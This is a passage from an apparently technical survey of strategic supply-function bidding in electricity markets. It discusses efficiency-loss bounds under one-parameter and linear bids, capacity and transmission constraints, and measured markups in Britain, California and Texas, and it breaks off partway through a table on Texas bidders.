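Total cost is 0.5 per cent above the minimum of 2,500, compared with 4.8 per cent under linear bids. If firm 1 raised the price by a dollar, it would lose about 2.2 units of sales here, against 0.56 units in the linear-bid equilibrium.

With only two firms, there is no equilibrium. Each firm's revenue is w₁ + w₂ minus its own bid, which equals its rival's bid. A firm that raises its bid therefore produces less for the same revenue, so both keep raising their bids. With three firms, each extra dollar a firm bids costs it 50 cents of revenue, which is enough to stop the bids from rising indefinitely.

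### The guarantees

Johari and Tsitsiklis prove their bound on cost by replacing each firm's cost function with a modified one, whose marginal cost is

(1 + s / ((N − 2)D)) × true marginal cost.

In equilibrium, this modified marginal cost equals the price for every active firm, unless one firm meets all demand alone. This is also the condition for dividing output to minimise the sum of the modified costs, so the equilibrium outputs are the ones an operator would choose if it treated the modified costs as the true costs. These outputs are unique for any convex costs, provided there are at least three firms.

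A firm sells between 0 and D units, so the multiplier is between 1 and 1 + 1/(N − 2). The modified cost of any output is then at least the true cost and at most 1 + 1/(N − 2) times the true cost. This gives a chain of inequalities:

true cost at equilibrium
≤ modified cost at equilibrium
≤ modified cost at the efficient outputs
≤ (1 + 1/(N − 2)) × true cost at the efficient outputs.

The middle step holds because the equilibrium minimises modified cost. In the three-firm market, the four figures are 2,513, 3,103, 3,125 and 5,000. The bound on the loss is 100 per cent, while the actual loss is 0.5 per cent. Most of the slack comes from the last step, which allows for one firm meeting all of demand, whereas firm 1's efficient share is only half. With ten firms, the bound is 12.5 per cent.

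The equilibrium price is also at most 1 + 1/(N − 2) times the competitive price. Total output is fixed, so at least one firm that would produce in competitive equilibrium produces no more than it would there. Its marginal cost is therefore no higher than the competitive price, and the equilibrium price is at most 1 + 1/(N − 2) times that marginal cost. In the three-firm market, where the competitive price is 50, the limit is 100. No firm's Lerner index can exceed 1/(N − 1), which is one half with three firms. These limits on the price and the Lerner index apply only if at least two firms produce. When a single firm meets all demand in equilibrium, the division of output is efficient.

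The cost bound cannot be improved without assuming more about costs. Suppose three firms serve a demand of 100 units. Firm 1 can make its first 99 units at 0.0001 each and any more at 1 each, while the other two firms' units cost 1.98 each. The cheapest plan is for firm 1 to make everything, at a total cost of about 1.01. In equilibrium, it makes only 99 units and the other two make half a unit each, which raises the total cost to about 1.99, or 97 per cent more. The ratio can be made as close to 2 as one likes by moving the point where firm 1's unit cost rises closer to 100 and making its earlier units cheaper.

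In this example the price is 1.99 instead of 1, so buyers pay 199 instead of 100, while the waste is only 0.98. The percentage loss is so large because the minimum cost is almost zero. A regulator would probably worry far more about the transfer to firm 1 than about the waste.

### One dominant firm among many

The bound of 1/(N − 2) implies that the loss vanishes as N grows, even if one firm keeps most of the market. Economists usually show that large markets become competitive by assuming that every firm is copied, so that each firm's share shrinks to zero, but this bound doesn't require that assumption.

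Suppose firm 1's efficient share is 75 per cent, nine equal small firms split the rest, and the competitive price is still 50. In equilibrium, firm 1 sells 73.4 units, the price is 53.4, and the waste is 0.14 per cent of the minimum cost. Under linear bids no firm sells more than half of demand, so the small firms would have to make at least 50 units instead of 25. The waste would then be at least a third of the minimum cost, however many small firms there were.

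N even includes firms that produce nothing. If seven firms with very high costs joined the original three-firm market, the price would fall from 67.9 to 52.3 and the waste from 13 to 0.5. Each of the seven would bid 5,232, which commits it to supply nothing at the equilibrium price but about 13 units at a price of 60. These commitments deter firm 1 from raising the price. The idle firms lose nothing as long as the price stays where they expect, but a firm whose units cost 500 each would lose heavily if it had to deliver.

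Every firm's curve also approaches total demand as the price rises. As Lin and Bitar point out, the bound assumes that each producer has enough capacity to meet all demand alone, which few power companies have.

### Is there a better one-number rule?

Johari and Tsitsiklis compare their rule with a whole class of others. In this class, every set of bids that are not all zero leads to exactly one price, no firm's curve exceeds D, and a firm can offer any quantity from 0 to D at any price by choosing the right number. A firm's profit must also be a concave function of its bid, for any convex costs and whether or not the firm takes the price as given. (Concave means that each further increase in the bid adds less profit than the last or reduces profit by more.)

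They find that every such rule for three or more firms has the form

S(p, w) = D − w/B(p),

where B is an increasing, concave function of the price. The worst ratio of equilibrium cost to minimum cost is at least 1 + 1/(N − 2) for all of them, and only B(p) proportional to p achieves it. With two firms, no rule in the class gives any limit.

This is because the rule B(p) = p makes rivals as responsive to price as any nonnegative, increasing, concave B can. A firm selling s units offers (D − s) × B′(p)/B(p) more when the price rises by a dollar. For every B in this class, B′(p)/B(p) is at most 1/p, and B(p) = p reaches that maximum. With B(p) = √p, rivals would respond half as much at the same price and outputs. In the three-firm market, the equilibrium price would be 104 instead of 67.9, and the waste would be 59 instead of 13.

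This result depends heavily on the requirement that profit be concave. Concavity makes equilibria easy to find, because a firm's bid is optimal if no small change to it would raise profit, but the authors acknowledge that they impose it for mathematical convenience. A rule outside the class might do better, though linear bids, which are outside it, do worse. They are excluded because a firm's revenue under q = bp is not concave in b.

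### Bounds for linear bids

The table below compares the two rules in three-firm markets. In every row, the competitive price is 50, and at the efficient outcome firms 2 and 3 each supply half of what firm 1 does not.

| Firm 1's efficient share | Price, D − w/p | Extra cost, D − w/p | Price, linear bids | Extra cost, linear bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 66.7 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 50% | 67.9 | 0.5% | 108.6 | 4.8% |
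| 75% | 75.4 | 3.0% | 175.5 | 47% |
| 98% | 96.3 | 1.6% | 1,896 | 1,192% |

Li and colleagues use a three-firm market of this kind to show that, with linear bids, no bound on the loss holds for all costs. As firm 1's costs fall towards zero, so does the minimum cost, but firm 1 still sells less than half of demand and its expensive rivals must produce the rest.

They do prove a bound that depends on the largest efficient output of any firm, q_max. If q_max is less than half of demand,

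cost at equilibrium ≤ (1 + q_max / (D − 2q_max)) × minimum cost.

The limit is 1.5 times the minimum cost if the largest efficient share is a quarter, 2 times if it is a third, and 5.5 times if it is 45 per cent. (Li and colleagues give 3/2 for a share of one third, but their formula gives 2.) In the original three-firm market, firm 1's efficient share is exactly half, so the formula gives no limit, although the actual loss is only 4.8 per cent. *Efficiency of Linear Supply Function Bidding in Electricity Markets*, by Xiao, Bandi and Wei, derives a bound of the same form for markets with capacity and transmission constraints.

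For N equal firms, the formula becomes 1 + 1/(N − 2), the same as Johari and Tsitsiklis's bound, even though there is no welfare loss when equal firms face fixed demand. The formula is more useful as a warning about large firms than as an estimate of the loss. Li and colleagues suggest splitting the largest participant or adding another large one.

Their limit on the price also depends on how much costs differ. It is the competitive price multiplied by (N − 1)/(N − 2) and by the ratio of the highest to the lowest marginal cost when all firms produce the same amount. In the original three-firm market, the limit is 200 and the actual price is 108.6.

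Tighter bounds are possible when marginal costs are straight lines through the origin. *Pricing with markups in industries with increasing marginal costs* (Correa, Figueroa and Stier-Moses, 2008) covers the case where each firm submits a multiple of its own cost curve, which here is a linear bid. If the two most efficient firms have equal costs, the loss is at most 50 per cent, whatever other firms are in the market. If three firms have similar costs and any others are less efficient, the loss is below 6.2 per cent, whereas the bound from Li and colleagues' formula could be as high as 100 per cent.

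A very inefficient third firm can bring the loss close to 50 per cent. Suppose two firms have marginal cost q and a third has marginal cost 10,000q. In the efficient outcome, the first two make almost 50 units each, at a total cost of about 2,500. Under linear bids, both withhold a little output, the price rises to about 5,000, and the third firm makes half a unit at a cost of about 1,240. Total cost is 49 per cent above the minimum. With the bids D − w/p, the price in the same market would be about 75, and total cost would exceed the minimum by less than 1.

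### When buyers also bid strategically

The bounds above assume that buyers take a fixed quantity at any price. Ndrio, Alshehri and Bose (2020), in *A Scalar-Parameterized Mechanism For Two-Sided Markets*, let buyers submit numbers too. At price p, a buyer who bids θ receives d₀ + θ/p units, where d₀ is the minimum it must have. A seller who bids θ supplies κ − θ/p units, where its capacity κ replaces the total demand used in the earlier supply curves. Buyers now gain by understating how much they value the good, just as sellers gain by overstating their costs.

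If no seller is pivotal, meaning that the others can meet all the minimum demands without it, there is exactly one equilibrium. Its welfare satisfies

welfare ≥ ¾ × value − [ζ / (ζ − κ)] × cost,

where value and cost are those of the efficient outcome and ζ is total capacity minus the buyers' minimum demands. The multiplier on cost falls to 4/3 when ζ is four times one seller's capacity, and keeps falling towards 1 as ζ grows.

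The three-quarters figure matches an older result for buyers competing for a fixed supply. Johari, Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2005) report in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game* that these buyers lose at most 25 per cent of the highest possible value. Suppose one buyer values every unit at 1 and many small buyers value every unit at ½. The first buyer should get everything, but it bids for only half to keep the price down, so total value falls by a quarter. Adding buyers doesn't remove this loss, because each small buyer's demand responds to the price in proportion to what it buys, as a small seller's supply does under linear bids.

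The three-quarters in Ndrio and colleagues' guarantee applies to value, so the guarantee for welfare is weaker. Suppose the efficient outcome has the same value and cost as in the equal-firms market, 3,750 and 1,250. With a multiplier of 4/3, the guaranteed welfare is 1,146 out of a maximum of 2,500, or 46 per cent. With the same multiplier, the guaranteed welfare is negative if the efficient cost exceeds nine-sixteenths of the value.

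The authors do not claim the bound is tight, and the loss in their numerical example is much smaller than the bound allows. With six sellers and five buyers, welfare stays above 90 per cent of the maximum once ζ reaches four times a seller's capacity, but it is only 40 per cent when there is little spare capacity. Alawad, uz Zaman and colleagues (2023), in *Prosumers Participation in Markets*, adapt the bids for participants who may either buy or sell. They prove that such a market also has a unique equilibrium, and illustrate the welfare loss with a case study.

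### Obstacles to using the rule

The curve D − w/p is negative at low prices, so a seller can have to buy. With three firms, this happens to any firm whose bid exceeds the other two bids combined. Suppose firms 1 and 2 submit the equilibrium bids from the table above, but firm 3 bids 10,000 by mistake. The price is then 93, the other two firms together produce 107.4 units, and firm 3 has to buy 7.4 units for about 690. No firm has to buy in equilibrium, but Johari and Tsitsiklis accept that the possibility would make firms nervous about joining such a market.

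A rule that excludes negative supply fails in another way if profit must still be concave for all convex costs. Revenue is then a concave, nonnegative function of the bid, so raising the bid never reduces it. Raising the bid also never increases the firm's output. Every firm therefore bids high whatever its costs, and an equilibrium for one set of costs is an equilibrium for any other. The operator cannot tell from the bids which firms can produce cheaply, so the loss has no limit.

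Johari and Tsitsiklis instead propose capping each firm's liability at a fixed sum. The equilibria stay the same. But if a firm made a mistake, the other firms would still produce too much, and the operator would have to cover any shortfall in payments. Too much electricity can destabilise a grid, although a real-time market might correct the surplus before delivery.

Another obstacle is that the operator has to know demand. Johari and Tsitsiklis consider this reasonable where firms can bid separately for each hour and forecasts are accurate. They also analyse a version in which firms choose w first and the operator inserts actual demand into the curves later. The cost bound still holds, but against a weaker standard, the lowest cost a planner could achieve if it had to fix each firm's percentage share of output before seeing demand.

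In that version, total payments depend only on the bids, so the price falls when demand rises. If firms made the equilibrium bids for a demand of 100 and demand turned out to be 200, the price would halve to 34, and firm 1 would have to produce 92.8 units, the last of which would cost it 92.8. Firms that expected such swings would adjust their bids, but the price would still be lowest when electricity was scarcest. Linear bids avoid this problem in the three-firm market, where the same bids are an equilibrium at every level of demand and the price rises with demand.

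To apply the bounds, the operator must also count independent owners. Garimidi and colleagues test their procurement rules by asking whether a bidder gains from entering under several names. Under the D − w/p rule, a second name would not help firm 1 if its rivals' bids stayed the same, because firm 1's residual demand would not change. But an operator that counted the second name as a fourth firm would expect a loss of at most 50 per cent, when the worst case with three firms is still 100 per cent.

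Johari and Tsitsiklis call their design "somewhat unintuitive" and present it mainly as a way to study how restricting bids can improve efficiency. The bounds do not cover electricity auctions, which accept stepped offers that firms can shape almost as they like. With unrestricted curves and known demand, the good outcome is still an equilibrium, because a firm whose rivals submitted D − w/p could not gain by submitting a curve of another shape. But it would be only one of many equilibria, some with much higher prices, and firms would have no particular reason to choose it.

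## Capacity limits and transmission lines

A firm that raises its price loses sales only to rivals that can produce and deliver more, and market shares don't show whether any can. Lin and Bitar (2017), in *A Structural Characterization of Market Power in Electric Power Networks*, cite an analysis by Sheffrin, who worked for California's grid operator, of the state's 2000–2001 power crisis. Sheffrin found that no producer had more than 20 per cent of the market, but producers with less than 10 per cent could often move the price.

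The residual supply index, which is the total capacity of a firm's rivals divided by demand, measures this directly. If the index is below 1, the rivals cannot meet demand alone and the firm is a pivotal supplier. Suppose ten equal firms face a demand of 100. If each can make 20 units, any firm's rivals can make 180, so the firm's index is 1.8. If each can make only 11, the rivals can make 99, so the index is 0.99 and every firm is pivotal. Each firm's share is 10 per cent and the HHI is 1,000 in both cases.

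The index also changes with demand from hour to hour, while an HHI based on installed capacity does not. Automatic systems for capping bids often use the index for this reason, according to *Strategic bid response under automated market power mitigation in electricity markets* (2025). Sheffrin found that prices were close to competitive on average when the largest supplier's index was at least 1.2.

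Limits on how fast plants can change their output can reduce market power, because they make it harder for a producer to withhold in one hour and sell in the next. In the case study in Liu and Conejo's *Impact of Ramping Constraints on Electricity Market Outcomes* (2026), these limits lower the average price from $32.60 to $30.27 in the equilibrium most profitable for producers.

### Congested lines

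Suppose a town uses 100 units. A line can bring in 60, and two local plants can make 50 and 30. Without the larger plant the town can get only 90 units, so that plant's owner is pivotal, even if it owns less than 1 per cent of the country's capacity.

A higher price in the town attracts more imports until the line is full. After that, imports cannot increase, so the owner loses fewer sales by raising the price. The owner can also cause the line to fill by producing less, because the town must then import more.

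A full line does not always create market power, though. *Simulating Arbitrage Optimization for Market Monitoring in Gas and Electricity Transmission Networks* (2026) gives an example with three locations where a full line forces the operator to use a more expensive generator. Prices then differ between locations even though nobody has overstated a cost. One generator can set the price only when demand behind the line rises to 50 megawatts.

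Como, Fagnani and colleagues (2025) prove in *Equilibria in Network-Constrained Markets with a System Operator* that if the operator maximises welfare, a price difference between two places means that some line is full. That line need not join the two places, because electricity spreads over every path in a loop. In their model of the Italian market at 8 p.m. on 24 October 2024, the price is €127 per megawatt-hour in the north and €197 in Sicily.

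Xu and Stiewe (2026), in *Competitive effects of transmission constraints in the German electricity market*, studied how scarce import capacity affects real plants. They compared the operation of 25 gas and coal units in 2022–2024 with a model in which every owner is a price taker. They counted a unit as suspected of withholding if it was idle when at least 95 per cent of the model's runs had it operating. When Germany had little room for more imports, a one-gigawatt drop in the remaining import capacity raised the odds of suspected withholding by 15 per cent.

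Since withholding can use up import capacity, Xu and Stiewe relied on changes in import headroom caused by wind, sunshine and demand in neighbouring countries. Without this adjustment the effect was not statistically significant, nor was it when they sorted the hours into ten groups by import headroom. The model may also understate the costs of plants that run mainly when imports are high, and so wrongly flag them in those hours. The result agrees with the theory but is fairly weak evidence for it.

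### Bids with a capacity limit

Lin and Bitar adapt the one-number bids D − w/p to firms with limited capacity. A firm with capacity X submits a number θ, and the operator treats it as the supply curve

S(p, θ) = X − θ/p.

The firm therefore holds back θ/p units of capacity at price p. It can choose θ but cannot misstate X, because most operators monitor and prohibit hiding capacity outright.

Their network consists of locations, called nodes, joined by lines of limited size. Demand at each node is fixed. The operator chooses each node's total output to minimise reported cost within the limits of the lines, and each node has its own price:

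price = (sum of θ at the node) / (total capacity at the node − output of the node).

Firms and the operator move at the same time. Each firm therefore takes its node's total output as given and competes only with the other firms there. When the price rises by a dollar, a rival with u units of unused capacity offers u/p more, so the markup formula gives

Lerner index = firm's output / rivals' unused capacity at the node.

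In the ten-firm example, each firm makes 10 units. If each firm has a capacity of 20, its rivals have 90 units of spare capacity, and its Lerner index is 0.11. If each has a capacity of 12, its rivals have 18 units of spare capacity, its Lerner index is 0.56, and the price is 2.25 times marginal cost.

### Bounds on cost and markups

To state their bounds, Lin and Bitar use the largest output a node could ever have to produce, given local demand and the lines leading out. A firm's market share is its capacity divided by that output, or 1 if its capacity is larger. Its residual supply index is the capacity of the other firms at its node, divided by the same output. Firms at other nodes don't count. If no firm is pivotal, an equilibrium exists, the division of output is unique, and

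cost at equilibrium ≤ (1 + largest value of share / (index − 1)) × minimum cost

Lerner index ≤ share / (share + index − 1).

The second bound applies to any firm producing below its capacity. The Lerner index could be as high as 0.83 for a firm with a share of 0.1 and an index of 1.02, but no higher than 0.2 for a firm with a share of 0.5 and an index of 3.

The proof of the cost bound follows Johari and Tsitsiklis's but uses a different multiplier on marginal cost, which is 1 plus the ratio of the firm's output to the amount by which its rivals' capacity exceeds the node's output.

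In the three-firm market, with all firms at one node and equal capacities, the equilibrium is as follows:

| Capacity of each firm | Residual supply index | Price | Actual extra cost | Bound on extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 67.9 | 0.5% | 100% |
| 75 | 1.5 | 85.4 | 1.0% | 150% |
| 60 | 1.2 | 137 | 1.8% | 300% |
| 55 | 1.1 | 223 | 2.3% | 550% |
| 51 | 1.02 | 909 | 2.8% | 2,550% |

As the index approaches 1, the price rises without limit, but the extra cost never exceeds 2.9 per cent, because all three firms raise their markups together. The bound on markups is much closer to the actual figures than the bound on cost is. At a capacity of 60, the markup bound limits firm 1's Lerner index to 0.75, and the actual value is 0.68.

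### Unbounded loss with pivotal suppliers

If some firms are pivotal, the extra cost can also be unlimited. Lin and Bitar prove this using two nodes, each with half of total demand, connected by a line with enough capacity that it never fills.

Suppose total demand is 100 units. Node 1 has three firms that can each make 40 units at a cost of 1 per unit, so together they could meet all demand at a total cost of 100. But any two can make only 80, so each is pivotal. Node 2 has three firms that can each make 60 units at a cost of 25.5 per unit. In equilibrium, node 1 makes 79 units and node 2 makes 21, at a total cost of about 615.

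As node 1's output approaches 80, its firms' markups grow without limit, so in this equilibrium the operator always buys more than 20 units from node 2. If node 2's unit cost were 250, the total cost would be about 5,100, or 51 times the minimum.

### A test on British prices

Lin and Bitar compared their theory with spot prices in Great Britain in the winter of 1999–2000. They used a chart by Newbery that plots these prices against the residual supply index of the generator with the most capacity not already sold under contract. Their markup bound implies

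price ≤ marginal cost × (1 + share / (index − 1)).

They had no data on the generator's share, so they set it to 1, the highest possible value. They took a marginal cost of £8 per megawatt-hour from the prices in the chart. The limit is then £88 at an index of 1.1, £24 at 1.5 and £16 at 2. Apart from a few outliers, the highest prices at each index lie close to this limit.

Lin and Bitar call the agreement striking because British generators submitted stepped offers rather than curves of the form X − θ/p. But the agreement is a weak test of the bound. The cost figure comes from the same prices that the curve is meant to predict, and a share of 1 makes the limit as loose as possible. With a share of 0.3, the limit at an index of 1.2 would be £20 instead of £48, and prices near the original curve would exceed it unless marginal cost was well above £8. The chart does support the general shape,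 since prices rise steeply as the index approaches 1.

### What simultaneous moves leave out

In real auctions, the operator chooses outputs after seeing the bids, so a firm that raises its bid may lose sales to firms at other nodes as well as at its own. Firms in Lin and Bitar's model ignore the possible loss to other nodes because they treat their own node's output as fixed. Lin and Bitar made this assumption because a general analysis of the sequential version seemed intractable.

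The assumption does not distort the predictions when the line is full, because imports cannot respond. In a two-node comparison, Lin and Bitar found that the two versions give the same predictions if the line is congested in the simultaneous version. If the line is so large that it never fills, the simultaneous version predicts higher markups and more waste.

Como and colleagues find the same in a model where firms choose quantities. Two producers with costs of x² serve markets with demands of 1 − p and 1 − p/2. With a large line, the price is 0.96 if the operator moves at the same time as the firms and 0.89 if it moves after them. Price takers would charge 0.80, so the predicted increase over that price is 0.16 with simultaneous moves and 0.09 when the operator moves second.

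The sequential version may have no equilibrium. In Como and colleagues' example, none exists when the line's capacity is between about 0.245 and 0.255. Near that capacity, a producer's best choice can jump between competing with the other producer and withholding enough to congest the line.

Another option is to let the operator choose the price differences between nodes while firms bid. According to Lin and Bitar, this gives the same results as sequential moves when lines are large, but it overstates competition when they are small.

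### When a larger line raises total cost

A larger line gives the operator more ways to meet demand, so it cannot raise the lowest possible cost. Lin and Bitar show that a larger line can still raise the actual cost, because the operator responds to reported costs. The effect resembles Braess's paradox, in which a new road increases drivers' total travel time.

In their example, two nodes each need 1 unit. Node 1 has three firms with a unit cost of 1, and node 2 has ten firms with a unit cost of 1.15. Every firm has a capacity of 1.02. Without a line between them, each node supplies itself. Firms at node 1 add a 32 per cent markup to their costs, while those at node 2 add only 1 per cent, so the price is higher at node 1 even though its firms have lower costs. When a line opens, the operator sends electricity from node 2 to node 1, which replaces production at a cost of 1 with production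 at 1.15.

| Line size | Price at node 1 | Price at node 2 | Total cost | Lowest possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.32 | 1.16 | 2.150 | 2.150 |
| 0.1 | 1.26 | 1.17 | 2.165 | 2.135 |
| 0.3 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 2.195 | 2.105 |
| 1 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 2.197 | 2.000 |

Buyers still gain from the line. Their total bill falls from 2.48 without it to 2.34 with a line of size 0.3, because competition from node 2 cuts the markups at node 1.

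For N equal firms with capacity K at a node producing q, the ratio of price to marginal cost is

r = 1 + q / (N × [(N − 1)K − q]).

Expanding the line raises total cost if and only if

r₁ / r₂ > marginal cost at node 2 / marginal cost at node 1,

where r₁ and r₂ are the ratios at the two nodes when the line is full in the direction of node 1. Without a line, the left side is 1.30 and the right side is 1.15, so the condition holds. As the line grows, node 1 produces less and its markup falls, until the two sides become equal at a size of about 0.3. If node 2's unit cost is 1.45, the condition fails for every line size, and a larger line never raises total cost.

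The bottom row of the table depends on simultaneous moves. If the line never filled, all thirteen firms would compete in one market. The same bids would then give a price of about 1.07, below node 2's costs, and node 1 would supply everything at the minimum cost of 2. The paradox is therefore more credible for small lines than for large ones.

More competition at the expensive node, node 2, can do the same damage. Lin and Bitar point out that adding firms there lowers markups at that node, which can draw still more production to it.

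### A bound for general networks

Xiao and colleagues derive a bound that depends on the layout of the network. Their firms submit the original bids D − w/p, every node has the same price, and the other suppliers can always meet demand if one leaves. With N suppliers, the extra cost as a share of minimum cost is at most

(largest output any supplier could deliver) / ((N − 2) × total demand).

The most a supplier can deliver is the smallest of three amounts: its capacity, total demand minus the other suppliers' minimum outputs, and local demand plus the effective limits of the lines at its node. The effective limit of a line in a loop can be lower than its physical limit, because other lines in the loop may reach their limits first.

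In the three-firm market, suppose firm 1's node uses 20 units and has two lines that can each carry 15 units away. Firm 1 can then deliver at most 50 units. If neither of the other firms can deliver more, the bound on the extra cost is 50 per cent instead of 100. Adding or enlarging lines at firm 1's node would raise the bound. Xiao and colleagues recommend spreading generating capacity and outgoing line capacity evenly among suppliers.

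The bound is tight for networks in which no line belongs to more than one loop. For any such layout, some combination of costs, demands and line limits brings the actual loss arbitrarily close to the bound. Most local distribution networks meet this condition because they have no loops.

Xiao and colleagues also tested the bound on a standard model of a grid with 1,888 nodes. With no congested lines, the actual extra cost was 0.75 per cent and the bound was 5.2 per cent. When 90 per cent of lines were congested, the actual extra cost was 0.89 per cent and the bound was 0.91 per cent. An older bound that does not account for the network stayed at 5.2 per cent throughout.

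So congestion lowered the bound while slightly raising the actual loss. The bound falls because full lines limit how much any one supplier can sell, but the model leaves out the main way congestion creates market power. In the model, each firm may choose only bids that keep every line within its limit, given the other firms' bids. Como and colleagues report the common objection that firms in such models behave as if they were prohibited from contributing to congestion. The owner of the larger plant in the town could not profit by withholding output to overload the line, and because the whole network has a single price, it could not charge the town more than anyone else.

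## Losses measured in electricity markets and in laboratories

Economists can measure markups more directly in electricity than in most industries because a power plant's marginal cost is mostly fuel. *Market Power in the England and Wales Wholesale Electricity Market 1995-2000* (Sweeting, 2004) reports that in January 1995 British generators paid £4.67 for coal containing one megawatt-hour of energy. A plant that turned 38 per cent of that energy into electricity would have spent about £12.30 on coal for each megawatt-hour it sold. Economists repeat this calculation for every plant and sort the results from cheapest to most expensive to get the industry's marginal cost curve. They then compare the actual price in a given hour with the cost of the last plant needed to meet demand.

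Another method uses the firms' bids, if the operator releases them. An economist can calculate the residual demand each firm faced and use its slope to find the markup a profit-maximising firm would have chosen. Subtracting that markup from the price gives an estimate of the firm's marginal cost. In the three-firm market, firm 1 sells 39.0 units at a price of 108.6, and its rivals' combined slope is 0.56. An economist who saw only the three bids would calculate a markup of 39.0/0.56, or about 70, and a marginal cost of 39, which is correct.

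The calculation works only if the firm maximises its profit. Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues (2019), in *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?*, point out that if firms may be bidding badly, many combinations of cost and behaviour fit the same prices. With data on costs as well as bids, economists can instead test whether firms bid as the theory predicts, as Hortaçsu and Puller (2008) did for Texas in *Understanding strategic bidding in multi-unit auctions*.

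### Contracts, start-up costs and outages

A firm that has sold some of its output in advance at a fixed price gains from a higher auction price only on the rest, so the markup formula should use output minus the amount already sold. If firm 1 had sold 20 of its 39 units in advance, the same three bids would imply a markup of 34 and a marginal cost of 75 instead of 39. Contracts are usually private, so this is a serious problem for the residual-demand method. Comparing prices with fuel costs requires no information about contracts, but it measures the markup without explaining it.

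The fuel-cost comparison usually leaves out start-up costs, so a bid that merely recovers the cost of starting a plant looks like a markup.

Studies of both kinds usually accept the capacity that firms declare to be available. If a firm falsely reports that a cheap plant has broken down, the last plant needed is a more expensive one, so the measured markup is too small.

### Britain's two dominant generators

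Wolfram (1999), in *Measuring Duopoly Power in the British Electricity Spot Market*, found much lower markups in England and Wales than Green and Newbery had predicted for the two dominant generators, National Power and PowerGen. Her estimates, some based on fuel costs and others on methods that don't need cost data, all put prices above marginal cost but well below what most models predicted. In *Electricity Markets*, Wolfram reports that the average price in 1992–94 was 25 per cent above the cost of the last plant needed, a Lerner index of 0.2.

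Wolfram considers three possible explanations, all of which were present: regulation, the threat of entry, and contracts between the generators and their customers. According to Newbery, the generating companies began in 1990 with one- to three-year contracts for virtually all their forecast output. Within a few months, new companies had signed contracts, mostly for 15 years, that supported about 5 gigawatts of gas-fired plant. According to Sweeting, Wolfram also found that markups responded less to large changes in contract cover than the theory predicts, but did respond to the regulator's actions. This suggests that the companies were holding back partly to avoid provoking the regulator.

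The companies' bids still followed the pattern the markup formula predicts. In *Strategic Bidding in a Multi-Unit Auction* (1998), Wolfram found larger markups on plants with high fuel costs, which run last, than on plants with low fuel costs. National Power, the larger company, bid more than PowerGen for plants with the same fuel costs. The bid for a given plant also rose slightly on days when more of the company's other capacity was available.

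On a given day, firms differed in their incentive to mark up their bids. All firms add markups when supply functions are smooth and demand is uncertain, but real offers come in steps, and the British companies bid against a published demand forecast. *Bidding asymmetries in multi-unit auctions* (Crawford, Crespo and Tauchen, 2007) shows that under these conditions one firm sets the price and marks up its bids, while the others do best to bid as if at cost and sell more at the higher price. The paper's data for 1993–95 support this, although both kinds of firm bid above cost to some extent. On 28 November 1993, National Power set the peak price with plants that cost less to run than its rivals' competing plants. Crawford and colleagues predict peak markups of 22 to 23 per cent, close to Wolfram's estimates.

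### Rising markups in a less concentrated market

Between 1995 and 2000, National Power and PowerGen's combined share of capacity fell from almost 65 per cent to less than 30 per cent, as they sold plants and new companies entered. The HHI based on capacity fell from over 2,500 to under 1,000. Sweeting compared prices with fuel costs in 100,721 half-hours and found that markups rose, though in theory they should have fallen. The average Lerner index was 0.04 in the financial year 1995/96, rose to 0.33 in 1998/99, and was still 0.29 in the summer of 2000. Adding £2 per megawatt-hour to the generators' costs lowers the index by a similar amount every year, so the increase remains.

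To test whether the two companies were maximising their profits, Sweeting raised or lowered all of a company's coal, gas and oil bids by the same percentage, left its rivals' bids unchanged, and recalculated its profit. He did this for Wednesdays throughout the period, with changes ranging from a 50 per cent cut to a doubling.

Without contracts, both companies would have earned much more in 1995 and 1996 by bidding higher. In the first quarter of 1996, the other generators could not have met demand without National Power in 4,303 of 4,366 half-hours. But if contracts covered 70 per cent of output, PowerGen's bids were close to the most profitable ones for most of this period, and National Power's were not far off. (Public evidence suggests that the true figure was as high as 90 per cent.)

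From late 1996 until 2000, however, the same assumption about contracts implies that each company would have earned more by lowering its bids and running the equivalent of two to four more large coal units. In 1998/99, National Power gave up about £464,000 a day in profit and PowerGen about £426,000. Start-up costs are too small to explain this. Between April and September 1997, lower bids by National Power would have meant about six more starts a day, at a total cost of roughly £15,000, and would have raised its profit by about £258,000.

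One explanation is tacit collusion, in which each company holds back output because it expects the other to do the same, without any agreement between them. This is plausible because the companies bid against each other every day and knew a good deal about each other's costs. Their combined output was also never significantly below the level that would have maximised their joint profit. Alternatively, the companies may have kept auction prices high to get better prices in their next contracts. That would not explain why, after October 1999, PowerGen produced less than would have been profitable even with no contracts. But both explanations could be true, and Sweeting does not claim to have separated them.

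Regulation also seems to have held markups down. In 1994 both companies promised the regulator to keep average prices below a cap for two years, and markups rose soon after the promise expired.

Buyers barely responded to the price, so most of the waste must have come from running costlier plants in place of cheaper ones. The Lerner index does not measure that waste, so a value of 0.33 does not mean that close to a third of the money was wasted.

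### California: the bill and the waste

California's crisis shows that payments and waste can differ widely. Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak estimated that spending on wholesale electricity rose from $2.04 billion in the summer of 1999 to $8.98 billion in the summer of 2000. They attributed 59 per cent of the increase, about $4.1 billion, to market power, 21 per cent to higher production costs, and 20 per cent to profits that firms would have earned even as price takers.

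The $4.1 billion is mainly a transfer from buyers to sellers. The waste is measured by how far actual production costs exceeded the competitive level. Hortaçsu and Puller report from the same study that this excess was 14 per cent in 2000. They also cite a later study by Mansur, who refined the method and found an excess of 3 to 8 per cent in PJM.

### Who bid well in Texas

The Texas study covers the balancing market, where the grid operator bought last-minute increases and reductions in output. Only 2 to 5 per cent of the state's electricity went through this market, and companies traded the rest through private contracts. Each company scheduled a fixed output a day ahead, then submitted a curve of up to 40 points showing how far it would raise or lower that output at each price. Hortaçsu and Puller studied the auctions for 6:00 to 6:15 p.m. on weekdays between September 2001 and January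 2003, leaving out hours with congested transmission lines. They counted only plants that were already running, so start-up costs did not matter.

The study worked out each company's contracts from its bids. A company that produces more than it has already sold gains from a higher price, so it should bid above marginal cost. If it produces less, it has to buy the difference, so it should bid below marginal cost to keep the price down. Its bid curve therefore crosses its marginal cost curve at the quantity it has sold in advance. This method doesn't require traders to choose the best markup, only to know whether they are producing more or less than that quantity, which the traders interviewed for the study did know.

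Hortaçsu and Puller then calculated the best bids for each company, given its rivals' actual bids. They scored each company on a scale from 0 per cent (the profit from staying out of the auction) to 100 per cent (the highest possible profit). The table shows six of the companies.

| Company | Average sales with best bids (MW) | Possible gain over not bidding ($ per hour) | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
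| Reliant | 507 | 4,333 | 79% |
| TXU | 441 | 3,159 | 39% |
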